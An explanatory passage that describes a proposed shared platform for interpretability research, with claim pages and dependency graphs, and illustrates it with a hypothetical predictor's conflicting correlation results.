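Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for interpretability research. They start with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks trained on group operations from abstract algebra work. A third paper found that both studies were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much for them to be compared.

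On the proposed platform, researchers could add comments, replications and negative results at any time. A claim could have its own page that collects evidence from several papers. A dependency graph would link the claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Researchers who disagreed about what a claim depends on could edit their own copies of the graph.

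For the invented predictor, one page could cover the correlation at the last prompt token and list the original 0.78 and the replication's 0.30, with the models, recipe and status of each. The colleague's 0.35 would go on a separate page, for the correlation at the response average. Both pages would link to the broader claim that the predictor works under any reasonable recipe, which the 0.35 counts against. If someone found that the probe was detecting question marks, the platform could flag all three claims, because they depend on the same probe set.

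The platform is still a proposal. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users, whom they have yet to recruit, and that a study can pass an audit and still be wrong. They also suggest scoring claims automatically by the weight of their supporting evidence. For correlations across models, such a score would be too high if it counted the results from layers 12 and 13 as separate support, so the graph would need to record which models each result used.
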